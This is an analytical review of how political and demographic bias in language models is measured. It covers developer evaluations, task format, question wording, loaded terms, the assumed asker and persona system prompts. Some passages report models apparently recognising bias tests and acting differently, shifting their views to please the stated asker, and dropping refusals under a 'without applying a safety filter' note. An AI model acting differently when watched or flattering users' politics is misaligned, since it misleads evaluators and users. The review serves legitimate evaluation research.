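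OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps had refused Convovo's question, although Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple workarounds. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) provides better evidence on ordinary use, because 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions in their own accounts just before the vote. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Convovo's 97 percent is therefore almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT tells its users to vote for Democrats. Parikh makes the narrower claim that the same lean could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in a race.

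### Two tests by developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Both companies sell the models they tested, and each tested for the behaviour it trains its models to show.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested only the company's own models. It used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, each written in a different political tone. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, also scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

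Among the older models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The widely reported 30 percent improvement in GPT-5 is therefore a drop of about 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. Charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias, so the average depends on how many of them the evaluator includes.

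OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all answers showed signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones.

Anthropic tested its competitors' models too. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* describes a set of 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the paired prompts are a request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and a request to argue that it weakens it. The main score is the share of pairs in which the two answers are similar in depth and engagement. Separate scores measure how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing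 views.

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent for even-handedness, far below GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 (94 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95 percent). Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, but it gave Grok a score one point higher than its own. The choice of task may have helped Claude more than the choice of judge did, because Anthropic's training rewards Claude for answers that do not reveal it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic published the test, so others can run it with a different judge.

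Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5 and Claude as judges on 250 prompts. They disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while Claude marked such pairs down. How far Llama 4 trails therefore depends partly on whether the judge counts a vague answer as fair treatment.

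### The political tests side by side

| Test | Task | Models | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers team, Sweden, summer 2026 | Write a text about a policy proposal | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral, through an API | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT mostly neutral; Grok more conservative than the rest on migration, crime and gender |
| Convovo, United States, October 2026 | Name one candidate, without hedging | GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, through APIs with web search | Matching of names to a list, with people checking unclear answers | GPT 97% Democrats and Grok 92% Republicans, leaving out refusals and other candidates |
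| Algorithms+Elections Project, United States, October–November 2026 | Give voting advice in a user's own account | ChatGPT | Two AI models | Outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Answer neutral and slanted questions | Four OpenAI models | GPT-5 thinking | Bias scores about 30% lower for GPT-5 than for earlier models |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Answer matching requests from left and right | Six companies' models or fewer, including Claude, GPT-5, Grok and Llama 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 95%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

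The first two rows appear to conflict, because GPT was neutral in Sweden and almost wholly Democratic in the United States. The task is a likely reason, since the Swedish requests left room for balance and Convovo's instruction did not allow it. But the contrast cannot be attributed to the task alone, because Convovo also tested newer versions of both models, in English instead of Swedish, on candidates instead of policies, and let them search the web.

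The order of the models also changes from test to test. OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six in Sweden, but in the Post's test, which had a 30-word limit, OpenAI's model gave both sides least often. Grok was more consistent. It was to the right of the other models on several Swedish issues and in the midterm test.

The tests also differ in how they treat evasive answers. A text that only calls an issue complex would probably count as neutral in the Swedish study. It would be left out of Convovo's percentages if it named no candidate. In Anthropic's test, the model could lose a point for it if it answered the matching request in full, and OpenAI's judge could penalise it as an unjustified refusal.

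### Rating, ranking and sharing out money

Researchers can isolate the effect of a task by giving the same models the same material in several formats. Two studies of demographic bias did this, and their findings partly conflict.

For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs and varied the claimants' names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in groups, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group.

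When rating, the models slightly favoured minority claimants over white ones, by 0.09 points for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. When ranking, they clearly reversed this bias only for Asian claimants, putting them 0.067 places lower than white ones, equivalent to losing one place in about 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants also ranked slightly lower, though chance could explain the difference, and Black claimants were neither favoured nor penalised.

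The difference between transparent and disguised tests was larger when models divided money. In transparent tests, the appeals in a group were identical apart from the names, and the median model gave every claimant the same amount in 100 percent of the groups that varied race. In disguised tests, Lukk mixed different appeals so that the names stood out less, and the median model paid equal amounts in only 2 percent of those groups. The average gap between white and minority claimants rose from $36 to $121. Some of the increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and more variable payments produce larger gaps even without discrimination.

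The disguise also affected some models more than others. Grok 4.20 divided the money equally in only about a third of the transparent groups that varied race, compared with a median of 100 percent. In the disguised groups, the median was 2 percent, so Grok could be at most two points below it. Because of this house-by-model interaction, an evaluator who counted equal splits would single out Grok with the transparent test but not with the disguised one. On Lukk's overall bias score, which combines the formats, seven of the fourteen models tie for first place.

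Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and chose their main comparison in advance. That comparison showed no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half of Lukk's figure. A larger sample ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as big as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the data on lending and triage were too imprecise to do so.

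The studies' different rules on ties may matter a great deal. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas Lukk asked for an order, so some of Lukk's ranking penalty may come from forcing models to separate claimants they would otherwise treat alike. The material may matter too. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their own five models, the results were in the same directions as Lukk's but too uncertain to count as a replication. So far, the evidence that a change of task can reverse demographic bias comes from one kind of decision, and the effects are small.

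The studies also bear on why models treat people so equally in transparent tests. Lukk suspected that the models recognise a bias test and behave accordingly, because they rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of need. But a cause of need is a reason to give someone more or less money. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models tied all of those as well, so they may simply give equal applications equal ranks. But they described 89 percent of the hobby comparisons as fairness tests, so recognising a test could also explain the ties.

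Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places. The standardised effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more than race or gender, but it may matter as much. An evaluator who always listed white applicants first could therefore mistake the effect of list order for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the order.

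### Different tasks, different behaviours

Evaluators with conflicting results can reply that they measured different things. GPT's neutral essays and its Democratic picks, for example, can both be accurate. A company that uses a model to score job applications one at a time needs a rating test, and a charity that divides a fund needs an allocation test. As Vohra and Ravikiran argue, passing in one format does not certify a model for another. The Swedish study is useful to someone who wants help with a speech, and Convovo's is useful to a developer whose product requires the model to make a recommendation.

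This reply is valid only for conclusions about the task itself. Parikh goes further by suggesting that forced choices reveal a lean that also affects ordinary conversations, which assumes that the two tasks measure something in common. Evaluators could test that assumption by giving the same model versions the same issues as a questionnaire, a forced choice and a writing request, then checking whether the models rank in the same order each time. Barmettler compared questionnaires with referendum votes and found that the lean did not carry over, which is a reason not to assume such links.

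The reply also doesn't cover every effect of a task. A charity might want to know how a model ranks claimants when ties aren't allowed, but if a model in a hiring test favours applicants because they are first on the list, that is an error whatever the test is for.

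## The wording of the question

Two evaluators who set the same task on the same topics may still phrase their questions differently. Pollsters have studied this problem since at least the 1940s, mainly with the split ballot. They calculate the wording effect from the average answers of the two randomly chosen halves of the sample:

wording effect = average answer to form 1 − average answer to form 2

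### What pollsters learned

In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, some Americans were asked whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "forbid" them. More people opposed allowing the speeches than supported forbidding them, although the two positions amount to the same policy. Similarly, in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, many more respondents say the country spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say it spends too little on "welfare".

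Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed four decades of experiments on question wording in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. In one experiment, 59.6 percent of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. Other respondents read the statement with the two causes swapped, and only 43.2 percent disagreed with it. Without a wording effect, the two figures would match. One likely cause is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

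Asking "Do you favour or oppose X?" instead of "Do you favour X?" usually makes little difference to the answers, but naming a specific alternative to X often makes a large one, partly because it introduces a new issue. Offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. Kalton and Schuman also knew of pairs of questions that gave very different results despite no visible difference in content, and they concluded that researchers could not yet say when a wording would matter. An evaluator's judgement that two versions of a question are equivalent is therefore only weak evidence that they will produce the same answers.

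A split ballot also cannot show which form of a question is right, only that the two forms produce different answers. Researchers can check a reported income against tax records, but they have no such record of a person's opinion on crime.

Experienced pollsters responded by distrusting levels and relying on comparisons between groups. They assumed that a wording moves every group's answers by about the same amount, so the effect cancels out when they subtract one group's figure from another's. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser named this assumption "form-resistant correlation". In the score equation, it means that wording produces a house effect but no interaction.

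Asking everyone the same question often makes a comparison between groups fair, but not always. When interviewers asked people what they most wanted in a job and offered five answers, men were more likely than women to choose pay or advancement. When people answered in their own words, that difference disappeared. Anyone who defends a ranking of models as fair because every model got the same wording is assuming that the wording affects all the models in the same way.

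### Giving every wording to every model

An evaluator can put every wording of a question to every model and measure the wording effect for each model, because a model that receives each wording in a new conversation doesn't remember its earlier answers. The differences between these effects are the wording-by-model interaction. A pollster can rarely put two wordings to the same person, who would remember the first answer when giving the second, and so can estimate such differences only between groups of people.

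The invented figures below show the percentage of each model's answers that a judge labels as left-leaning.

| Model | Form 1 | Form 2 | Wording effect | Difference from average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 46 | 16 | +8 |
| B | 54 | 50 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | 52 | 44 | 8 | 0 |

Scores are 8 points higher on average with form 1 than with form 2. But the difference is 16 points for A and 4 for B, so A ranks first with form 1 and B ranks first with form 2. C ranks last with either form because its scores are far enough below the others.

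The evaluator also has to rule out chance. Suppose each percentage comes from 200 independent answers. A's wording effect is 12 points larger than B's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the apparent interaction could be noise. Putting the same 200 questions in both forms would usually narrow the margin, because differences between the questions would cancel out. Repeating one form word for word would show how much the answers vary by chance.

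### Five ways to ask whether a model agrees

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, ran a test of this kind. They showed eight models 200 statements expressing stereotypes, for example about religion, age or disability, and asked about each statement in five ways:

- Do you agree with this statement?
- Is this a statement you agree with?
- Would you say that you agree with this statement?
- Do you agree with the claim expressed in this statement?
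- Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?

The models had to answer yes or no and add a one-sentence reason. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. In 274 of the 1,600 model-statement pairs (17.1 percent), the model still changed its answer at least once across the five wordings.

Some of these changes were not caused by the wording, because models are not perfectly consistent even at a temperature of zero. When the researchers put 40 of the statements to each model three times in identical words, the answer changed in 6.3 percent of combinations of model and statement. Five wordings give a model more chances to change its answer than three repeats do, so the researchers also calculated the rate for every possible set of three wordings, which averaged 10.5 percent. On these figures, about three-fifths of the changes would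 have occurred without any rewording.

It is uncertain whether the remaining 4 points would hold for models in general. The 95 percent interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points if the calculation treats every combination of model and statement as independent, but −0.5 to 9.0 points if it allows for similarities among answers from the same model. The models also differed widely. For one, rewording changed answers 15 points more often than repetition did, and for another, 8 points less often.

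The last wording on the list changed answers the most. An average of 11.6 percent of answers changed in the six sets of three wordings that included it, compared with 8.9 percent in the four sets without it. Its phrase "Taking the statement as written" may not be a pure paraphrase, since it discourages a model from qualifying or reinterpreting the statement before answering.

The evidence that wording changes the level is stronger. A model's score was the percentage of statements it endorsed. Across the five wordings, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 5 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, 10 for GPT-5.4, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Noise would explain only a small part of this. Two identical calls disagreed on about 4 percent of statements. If those disagreements went in random directions, five repeats of one wording would typically produce scores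 within 2 or 3 points of each other.

The order of the models was more stable. The researchers compared the ranking under each wording with a ranking based on all five. Four of the wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models, and the "as written" form reversed four. GPT-OSS 20B endorsed the fewest stereotypes under every wording. The models in the middle moved most. Claude ranked from third to sixth, and DeepSeek V3 from fourth to seventh. Changing the task changed the order more than rewording did. When the researchers turned the same 200 statements into four different tasks, nine of the 28 pairs changed places at least once.

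### Rewording the instruction

Most studies of political questionnaires have reworded the instruction that comes with each statement but not the statement itself. Röttger and colleagues started this work in 2024 by showing that a model's position on the Political Compass Test could shift after minor paraphrases or changes to the rules about choosing an option. Their results cast doubt on every ranking that relied on a single prompt.

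Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, using phrases derived from the earlier study's. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, and introduced the statements with ten different phrases, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". They then divided the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the phrase and a remainder. On the Political Compass's economic axis, the model accounted for 97 percent of the variation and the phrase for about half a percent. The phrase had no statistically significant effect on any axis of the three questionnaires.

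This is good evidence that the ten phrases are interchangeable in that setting. The rest of the prompt never changed. It described the task as answering a standardised survey, listed the permitted options and required a one-code answer. The researchers also kept the statements the same, because rewording a standardised questionnaire can change what it measures.

The models' economic scores may have varied no more across the ten phrases than they would have if one phrase had been repeated. The standard deviation of a model's score across the phrases was between 0.1 and 0.4 points on a scale from −10 to 10. In a separate part of the study, 26 other models answered the same prompt ten times, and their standard deviations ranged from 0 to 0.9.

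The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence that similar models would keep the same order. A share of variance depends on how far apart the models are, and these were far apart. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged +3.0 on the economic axis, and the other six averaged between −2.5 and −6.3. But Llama 4 Maverick and a Qwen model from Alibaba differed by only 0.14 points, less than either model's typical variation between phrases, so they could easily swap places from one phrase to the next.

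Because each model answered only once per phrase, the design also cannot separate noise from interaction, where a phrase affects some models more than others. On one questionnaire's authority axis, about a quarter of the variation remained after accounting for the separate effects of model and phrase. Some or all of that quarter could come from interaction.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied much more at once. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families under 300 combinations of settings. The settings included five kinds of instruction, some of which presented the test as role play, demanded an immediate answer or described the task as classification. Instruction phrasing, language and answer format were among the main influences on the scores. The instructions differed from one another more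 than Sakhawat and colleagues' ten phrases did, which is probably one reason for the larger effect.

A ranking based on thousands of differently worded items depends less on the phrasing of any one. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, replaced the usual few dozen statements with 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. They had models vote for or against each motion and compared the results with the parties' real votes. They also removed the motions' introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the clauses proposing action.

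The models came out broadly centre-left in all three countries, and Chen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they paraphrased the prompts. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The centre-left finding concerns the models' general position, and their ranking could change while the group stayed centre-left. Using many motions also cannot remove an effect that all the motions share, such as that of having to answer only "for" or "against".

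### Loaded terms

Evaluators also have to choose between terms that people on different political sides use for the same thing. This choice has larger effects than paraphrasing, which is meant to keep a question's meaning, and the effects mostly go in a predictable direction.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, wrote pairs of questions that differed only in such terms. One version might say "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". They put the questions to ten models, on ten topics in American, British and Australian politics, and placed the answers on a five-point scale. The models either chose from five options or wrote free-form answers, which three language models scored.

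All ten models leaned towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, in both formats. The average difference between the two versions was 0.74 points. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models, which are available only through their developers' services.

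Closed models varied widely around their average. When choosing from options, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 1 percent. If one evaluator tested these three models with only one side's vocabulary and another used only the opposing side's, they could disagree widely about how far left or right GPT-6 Luna is relative to the other two.

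The wording effects show the same interaction. With multiple-choice answers, the difference between the two versions ranged from 0.16 points for the least affected model to 1.55 for the most affected. Switching from one side's terms to the other's would therefore move these two models by 1.4 points relative to each other, on a scale whose ends are 4 points apart. The effect also varied by topic, averaging 1.10 points across all ten models for questions about Gaza, 1.01 for gun control and 0.28 for immigration.

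These experiments do not separate the effect of a word's sound from the effect of its meaning. "Illegal immigrants" asserts something about the people it describes that "undocumented migrants" leaves out, and that difference may reasonably change a model's answer. The General Social Survey's question has the same ambiguity, since "welfare" may bring particular government programmes to mind and "assistance to the poor" may not. The cause hardly matters for an evaluator, because someone has to choose a term and either choice can change the score.

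### Loaded premises

A question can also include a claim that favours one side. An immigration question might mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth before asking about policy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested such premises on the same ten models and found an average difference of 1.14 points between the two sides' versions, compared with 0.74 for terms. In free text, Mistral Large moved by 2.21 points, more than half the scale.

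The multiple-choice part of this result is hard to interpret, because the models rated two separate statements instead of two versions of one question. Suppose a model rates its agreement at 4 out of 5 for two compatible statements, that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy. The researchers' scoring turns the first answer into a 2, because agreement with that statement counts against immigration. The model then appears to have moved by 2 points, even though its two answers are consistent. A habit of agreeing would have the same effect, as it did with the two statements about crime in Kalton and Schuman's review.

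Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that the multiple-choice figures do not isolate a change in policy stance. The free-text answers have a related problem, because a model may be responding to the claim it was given rather than revising its view of the policy. The result for loaded terms is therefore better evidence that wording changes a model's expressed position, although the effect is smaller.

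Instructions can make a model more willing to accept a premise. One of the notes that Debevc and colleagues added to their prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, the note shifted all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end of the social axis, by between 0.6 and 3.1 points on the 20-point scale. Agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by an average of 1.3 steps on a four-option scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. An evaluator who added a similar note to prevent refusals would also change the political scores.

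Using equal numbers of questions from each side, as Anthropic does with its paired prompts, fully cancels the effect of loaded wording only if the two sides' wordings have equal and opposite effects. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, wording from the side coded as "pro", broadly the liberal side, moved answers 0.74 points in its own direction compared with questions from national election surveys. Wording from the other side moved them only 0.23 points in its direction. An equal mix would therefore leave the average about a quarter of a point away from the survey questions' result. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones, which suggests a similar asymmetry, although its score measured something different.

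### Why some studies find stability and others fragility

The five studies changed different parts of the prompt, allowed different answers and looked for different consequences.

| Study | What changed | Permitted answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Phrase before each statement | Four or five options | Almost no effect on the score |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompt around each motion | For or against, plus abstain in Spain | Same general political position |
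| Debevc and colleagues | Instruction, language, option order and other settings | Four options | Clear shifts in the score |
| Gan and colleagues | The question about each statement | Yes or no | Scores moved by 5 to 14 points; order mostly stable |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Political terms and premises | Five options or free text | Answers moved towards the side the wording favoured |

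The extent of the wording change explains part of the pattern. A new introductory phrase did not change the substance of the question, while a loaded term or premise gave the model new information about the issue or the person asking. The critic who tested the Post's system prompt sentence by sentence likewise found that the word limit, which restricts what an answer can contain, had the largest effect.

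Model size also explains some of the fragility. Debevc and colleagues checked whether a model's individual answers pointed in a consistent political direction, with 50 percent expected by chance. On economic statements, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 50 percent and the 27-billion version scored 71 percent. The smallest model's position near the centre of the Political Compass therefore reflected inconsistent answers, not moderate views. When the same researchers had the models identify hate speech, rewording the instruction typically moved the smallest model's average probability of saying "hate" by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other seven models.

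But larger models are not reliably more stable. In Gan and colleagues' test, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS had the narrowest range of scores and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the widest, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent commercial model. Size seems to matter most among the smallest models, which barely respond to the content of the statements. For larger models, an evaluator has to measure each one's sensitivity rather than infer it from size.

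The answer format affects how large a change looks. If a slight rewording moves a model's probability of answering yes from 51 to 49 percent, an evaluator who always takes the more probable option will record a reversed answer, while one who records the probabilities will see a change of 2 percentage points. Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature and found that low temperatures made the models' answers less random but more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Gan and colleagues used yes-or-no answers at zero temperature, which was therefore likely to produce many reversals.

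Free text gives a model more room to express a mixed view. In the seven open-weight models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 24.0 percent of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 percent of free-text pairs. The free-text figure ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which of the three language models did the scoring, so the advantage of free text may be smaller than it looks. Loaded premises, however, had larger effects in free text than in multiple choice for eight of the ten models.

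Within a single test, a model's answers, score and rank can differ greatly in stability. If a model changes ten answers out of 100 from yes to no and another ten from no to yes, a fifth of its answers have changed but its score has not. A house effect can change every model's score without changing the ranking. One researcher can therefore correctly report that wording changes many answers, and another, from the same data, that it hardly affects the ranking.

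When question wordings are nearly equivalent, the evidence supports trusting large differences between models and distrusting small ones. It gives no comparable support for trusting a model's exact level, or a ranking based on questions with loaded terms. The evaluator's choice of words may determine those results.

### Testing with several wordings

Evaluators can use more wordings without collecting more answers. Gan and colleagues simulated evaluators who collected only 200 answers per model, using a larger set of answers to 360 prompt templates. The templates varied in wording, task, tone, the role assigned to the model and the attributed point of view. Evaluators who used one template for all 200 answers got estimates that differed from a model's average over the full set by 10.6 percentage points on average, and they put 20.6 percent of pairs of models in the wrong order. Spreading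 the 200 answers at random across templates reduced these errors to 1.9 points and 4.8 percent of pairs.

Part of this improvement comes from the simulation's design, because the simulated evaluators were estimating the average of the same templates they sampled from. Many of the templates also differed in more than wording. The result still shows how badly one template can represent a broader set, and how little extra effort an evaluator needs to avoid relying on one. In 1982, Kalton and Schuman similarly advised pollsters to measure any important concept with several questions that differ in form, wording and context.

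The evaluator still has to decide which wordings belong in the set. An evaluator who learned that "taking the statement as written" had reordered the middle of a table would probably want to correct for it, since nobody sets out to measure that phrase's effect. But a researcher who wants to know what models tell people on each side of a debate needs questions that use both sides' loaded terms, and averaging the answers would hide any difference between them. Someone who wants to know what most users see should weight the wordings by how often people use them, but none of these five studies did so. Gan and colleagues weighted every condition equally and say that their average does not represent real use.

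Publishing each model's score under each wording, alongside the average, would let readers see whether a change of wording moved all the models' scores together or only some of them.

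## The assumed asker, the language and the system prompt

People adjust their answers to whoever is asking. Anderson, Silver and Abramson showed in 1988 that, in American election studies, Black respondents' answers to questions about race depended partly on the interviewer's race. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect, and they can measure it by assigning interviewers to respondents at random.

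A test of language models has no interviewer, and most evaluators send the question without saying who is asking. The form of the prompt still gives clues about the asker. A multiple-choice question on abortion that requires a one-letter answer looks like a survey, and few people write to a chatbot that way. If a model tailors its answer to the kind of person likely to send such a prompt, its score partly depends on the assumed asker.

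### Telling the model who is asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied the asker's stated identity and kept the questions the same. They tested six models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz and 1,540 from the American Trends Panel, Pew's regular survey of American adults. They first presented every item without saying who was asking. Then they repeated both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, adding an opening sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

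For the panel questions, the researchers knew how real Democrats and Republicans had answered. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a model's answer was from each party's answers. This distance is the number of steps along the scale that separate two sets of answers. If a model picks the first of four options and Democrats split evenly between the first and second, the distance is half a step out of a possible three, or 0.17. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'.

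| Stated asker | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue lowered the models' shares by 28 to 62 percentage points, and the progressive cue raised them by 10 to 17. When the asker was a university researcher studying AI, each model's share stayed within 5 points of its share with no stated asker. An opening sentence therefore makes little difference unless it includes a political cue.

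Törnberg and Schimmel use average distances instead of shares and calculate that the conservative cue had eight times the effect of the progressive one. Part of this asymmetry comes from where the models start. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions can raise that share by at most 23 to 30 percentage points. The progressive cue produced about 40 to 70 percent of that possible increase, while the conservative cue removed about 40 to 80 percent of the original share. By this measure, the effects of the two cues differ by much less than a factor of eight.

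The opening sentence is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could read it as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift probably comes from the model following an instruction. Another version avoids the ambiguity by introducing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It also moved answers to the right, though by less, so at least some of the effect comes from the asker's identity.

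### Does the default asker explain the left lean?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models lean left in ordinary tests partly because they assume a left-leaning asker. They took the 30 most partisan panel questions and had the models name the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving their own. With no stated asker, the models named the answer Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time and the one Republicans prefer 11 percent of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87 percent of the time for a progressive asker and 19 percent for a conservative one. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker in their own words, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure.

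The same study also contains evidence against this explanation. The models rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. A model may name the Democratic answer as the one a centrist researcher wants because it considers that answer correct, rather than because it thinks the researcher is a Democrat.

The researchers also tried three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American, a retiree and a student doing civics homework. If the left lean were mostly an effort to please academics, it should have shrunk considerably for a retiree. The retiree and the ordinary American moved the models' answers away from the Democrats' answers only about 7 percent as far as the conservative Republican did, and the student hardly moved them. All three introductions still mentioned a survey or a class, so these askers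 may have partly resembled the default one.

The study is strong evidence that models adapt to an asker's stated politics. It is much weaker evidence that a guess about the asker causes the left lean other evaluators report, and Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would disappear under a truly neutral prompt.

### What the asker does to the order

The conservative cue affected some models far more than others. Törnberg and Schimmel give Political Compass scores under both conditions for four of the six models, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

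| Model | No stated asker | Conservative Republican | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 | 1.54 |

DeepSeek-R1 goes from second furthest left to furthest right. GPT-4o is the only one of the six models that stays left of centre, so it becomes the most left-wing of the four in the table without having moved left. Four of the six possible pairs of models in the table switch order.

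The default ranking was fragile because only 0.24 points separate the four models. An earlier run of the same test with no stated asker gave Gemini −1.23, a difference of 0.08 from the figure in the table. But under the conservative cue, GPT-4o is almost a full point from its nearest neighbour, a gap that is hard to attribute to noise. An evaluator who tested only with the default prompt would report four similar models and miss a large difference in how they treat conservative users.

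Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models leaning further left by default moved further right under the conservative cue, with a correlation of 0.80. They see this as a sign of accommodation, because a model with firm left-wing views should resist the cue. But the shift is the score under the cue minus the default score, so if two models finish in the same place, the one that started further left has moved further by definition.

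The published averages for the 30 most partisan questions show how much this matters. Across the six models, distance from the Democrats' answers has a standard deviation of 0.053 by default and 0.076 under the conservative cue. If the two sets of scores were completely unrelated, the correlation between left lean and shift would still be:

0.053 / √(0.053² + 0.076²) = 0.57

The actual correlation on these questions is 0.83. The excess arises because models that were closer to the Democrats by default tended to be further from them under the cue, as with GPT-5, which went from closest to furthest. But the correlation between the default and cued scores is only −0.55, and with six models chance would produce one at least that strong about a quarter of the time. The reported 0.80 therefore adds little to the evidence for accommodation, which comes mainly from the shifts themselves.

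### Personas in the system prompt

A system prompt can also assign political views to the model itself. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a 70-item political questionnaire under a baseline system prompt and 12 persona prompts. The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each at three levels from moderate to radical. The persona prompts addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe". Ten repeats produced 63,700 responses, which the researchers divided into the parts of the score equation.

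| Axis | Variance due to the system prompt | Due to the model | Due to their interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Society (progress or tradition) | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Bućan and colleagues found that the system prompt accounted for 92 percent of the variance on a diplomatic axis and 96 percent on a government axis, while the model again accounted for less than 3 percent. Sakhawat and colleagues had found almost the reverse when they changed only the phrase that introduced each statement. The two results are compatible because a share of variance depends on what the researchers varied, and Bućan and colleagues made a much larger change, telling the same model to be a revolutionary in one condition and a hardliner in another.

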